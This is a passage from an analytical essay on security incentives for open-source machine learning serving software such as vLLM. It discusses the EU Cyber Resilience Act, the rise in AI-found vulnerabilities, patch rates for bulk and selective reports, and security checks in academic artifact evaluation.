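Open-source licences normally disclaim liability for damage the software causes, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes companies that sell software in the EU responsible for its security. They must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

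Few of these duties apply yet. Under the timetable in the 2024 text, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities starts on 11 September 2026, and manufacturers must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Companies may therefore be preparing for the Act in December 2026, but nobody can yet measure its effect on the security of their products.

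The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. The PyTorch Foundation seems to have a role much like this at vLLM. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

The Act has no blanket exemption for university code, because it applies to any software supplied as part of a commercial activity. A laboratory that publishes free code with a paper normally won't be covered, but a company that later sells a product containing the code will be. Purely hosted services are mostly not covered either, so Inferact might avoid these duties if it only ran vLLM for customers and didn't sell them a copy.

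This arrangement puts the cost on the company that earns the money rather than on the student who gave the code away. Manufacturers must also check the open-source components they use, report flaws to their maintainers, and share any fix they write. These duties could matter a good deal for research code, where Bhatia and colleagues found that only a tiny share of forks ever improved the original, partly because nobody had to send changes back.

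### Finding flaws has become cheap

AI has changed the search for vulnerabilities more than any law has. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews what AI systems can do and compares it with ten years of public records. It concludes that by October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Within about ten months of the first system, models that anyone can download could find and confirm flaws at a similar level.

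The number of new CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated critical or high severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Lbath and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Less than 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder, but most don't name any tool.

GitHub's database shows a similar jump. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from the start of 2026 to 23 September, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 in each of the previous three years. One project, openclaw, accounted for 629 of them, too few to explain the growth.

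The time vendors take to fix a flaw has hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives software vendors 120 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome browser is a partial exception. Its developers fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI finder, faster than they did for other outside reports.

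Whether anyone fixes a flaw seems to depend on how it is reported. Lbath and colleagues distinguish programmes that send a few carefully chosen reports from those that send them in bulk. The table gives some of their figures.

| Programme | Type | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google) | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
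| Patch the Planet | Bulk reports | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | Bulk reports | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The three bulk programmes led to 1,135 fixes, almost ten times as many as the two selective ones, so the low share of reports fixed doesn't mean that bulk reporting failed. The bulk programmes also left about 6,000 reports unfixed. Some of those reports may be recent, minor or wrong, and Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes covered different software. The share was also low before language models, when developers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days.

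For a small research project, the backlog is the more important number. A maintainer who receives 50 reports has to work out which are real before fixing any, and earns no citations for this work. Bounties made sense when finding flaws was the expensive part. Lbath and colleagues now advise funders to spend more on reviews and repairs than on finding more flaws.

AI can also write fixes. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories whose linked code changes credited an AI coding agent. These advisories took a mean of 22 days to pass GitHub's review, compared with 19 days for others published in the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. Review time doesn't show whether the agent produced the fix any sooner. However quickly AI writes a fix, vLLM accepts it only if a person has reviewed every changed line.

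Companies that search their own code for flaws have gained the most so far. Three vendors shipped many times more fixes after doing this, presumably because the people who found the flaws could also repair them. Inferact and RadixArk could do the same. Luu describes an AI tool at vLLM that investigates failed tests each night, proposes reverting about 1.5 changes a day, and identifies the right change around 70% of the time. The tool looks for changes that break the tests, and Luu doesn't mention a similar one for vulnerabilities.

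It is also unclear whether machine learning projects have benefited much from the special programmes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues don't report separate results for machine learning software. A project such as vLLM could benefit indirectly if a partner that depends on it scans the code, but nobody would act on findings in the paper repositories that have no maintainer.

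### Does new code still have a grace period?

Firefox's frequent releases seemed to protect its users because attackers needed time to learn unfamiliar code. An AI agent can read each new feature on the day it appears, at a cost of a few dollars. In principle, this should shorten or end this period of protection.

Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browsers within hours of seeing the public fix. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced a complete attack in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Keeping the strongest models away from attackers therefore gives defenders a few months at most.

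Yet attackers don't seem to have sped up. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used. For flaws added to the list within 90 days of getting a CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public attack code took slightly longer to appear in 2026 than before. Lbath and colleagues can't say whether defenders are keeping up or attackers haven't yet used these tools widely.

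These records measure how soon an attack follows the announcement of a flaw, while the Firefox study measured how long a flaw stays hidden after someone writes it, so the records don't directly test the grace period. The evidence on hidden flaws is indirect. Severe flaws at least ten years old were found 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025, so old code is clearly being searched thoroughly. That doesn't show that new code is safe, since the same tools can search both.

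vLLM's developers would be unwise to rely on a grace period. A fix can sit in the public code for up to about three weeks before it reaches a regular release, and an attacker with a good model may need only hours to work out what it repairs. Several people may also find the same flaw at once. By one estimate from before these tools, others rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year. But three separate parties reported the flaw in Red Hat's vLLM bulletin, and three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in 2026. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. If that becomes normal, putting off a repair will be riskier than it was when few people were looking.

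### Academic credit has barely moved

In 2011, a software engineering conference became the first to evaluate the code behind papers. Many conferences now award badges to code that passes, and USENIX Security, a leading security conference, requires authors to release their code. But no major machine learning or security conference appears to judge the code on its security.

Rani and Rossow worry that readers may trust code more because a respected security conference accepted the paper. They propose adding a security check called SAFE to artifact evaluation, in which a language model reviews the scanners' warnings, as it did in their study. Their scan produced an average of about 95 warnings per release. At $0.23 per warning, a check would cost around $22, which conferences could easily afford.

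Deciding what to do with the results is harder. Some security papers contain vulnerable code on purpose, so a simple pass mark would be unfair. At conferences where releasing code is voluntary, a strict requirement might also persuade some authors not to release theirs. Publishing the warnings beside the code would avoid both problems and help anyone who later wants to use the code in a public service, but it would give authors a weaker reason to fix anything than a requirement would. A badge awarded at publication also would not reward an author who repairs a flaw three years later.

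The potential financial reward for writing popular research software has grown enormously. Woosuk Kwon, who led the work on the PagedAttention paper, co-founded a company that investors valued at $800 million less than three years later. Few students will repeat this, but the possibility gives ambitious ones another reason to build fast software that many people adopt. vLLM became widely used because of its speed, despite sending unencrypted traffic between machines.

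### Then and now

The table compares the incentives when these projects were mainly research with those in December 2026.

| Incentive | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money for security staff | Stronger | SiliconANGLE and RadixArk report $250 million of funding, though vLLM lists one security specialist among 61 committers |
| Responsibility for handling reports | Stronger at vLLM, unclear at SGLang | vLLM has a four-person team, while CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang in July 2026 |
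| Demands from customers | Stronger | Red Hat ships safer defaults, and vLLM supports approved cryptography |
| Legal duties | Stronger for sellers, unchanged for most authors of papers | The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial supply, but most duties start in December 2027 |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Stronger | Huntr pays for flaws in AI projects, and Lbath and colleagues count 2.6 times as many credited finders as a year earlier |
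| Rewards for fixing reported flaws | Unchanged for most projects | Lbath and colleagues found that developers fixed only 5% to 26% of bulk reports |
| Risk of leaving a flaw for later | Stronger in demonstrations, unchanged in records of attacks | Lbath and colleagues describe attacks within hours of a fix, but no fall in the usual time to attack |
| Rewards for speed and new models | Stronger | Both companies promise them to investors, and vLLM makes performance its top priority |
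| Academic credit for secure code | Unchanged | Rani found no security criterion in artifact evaluation |
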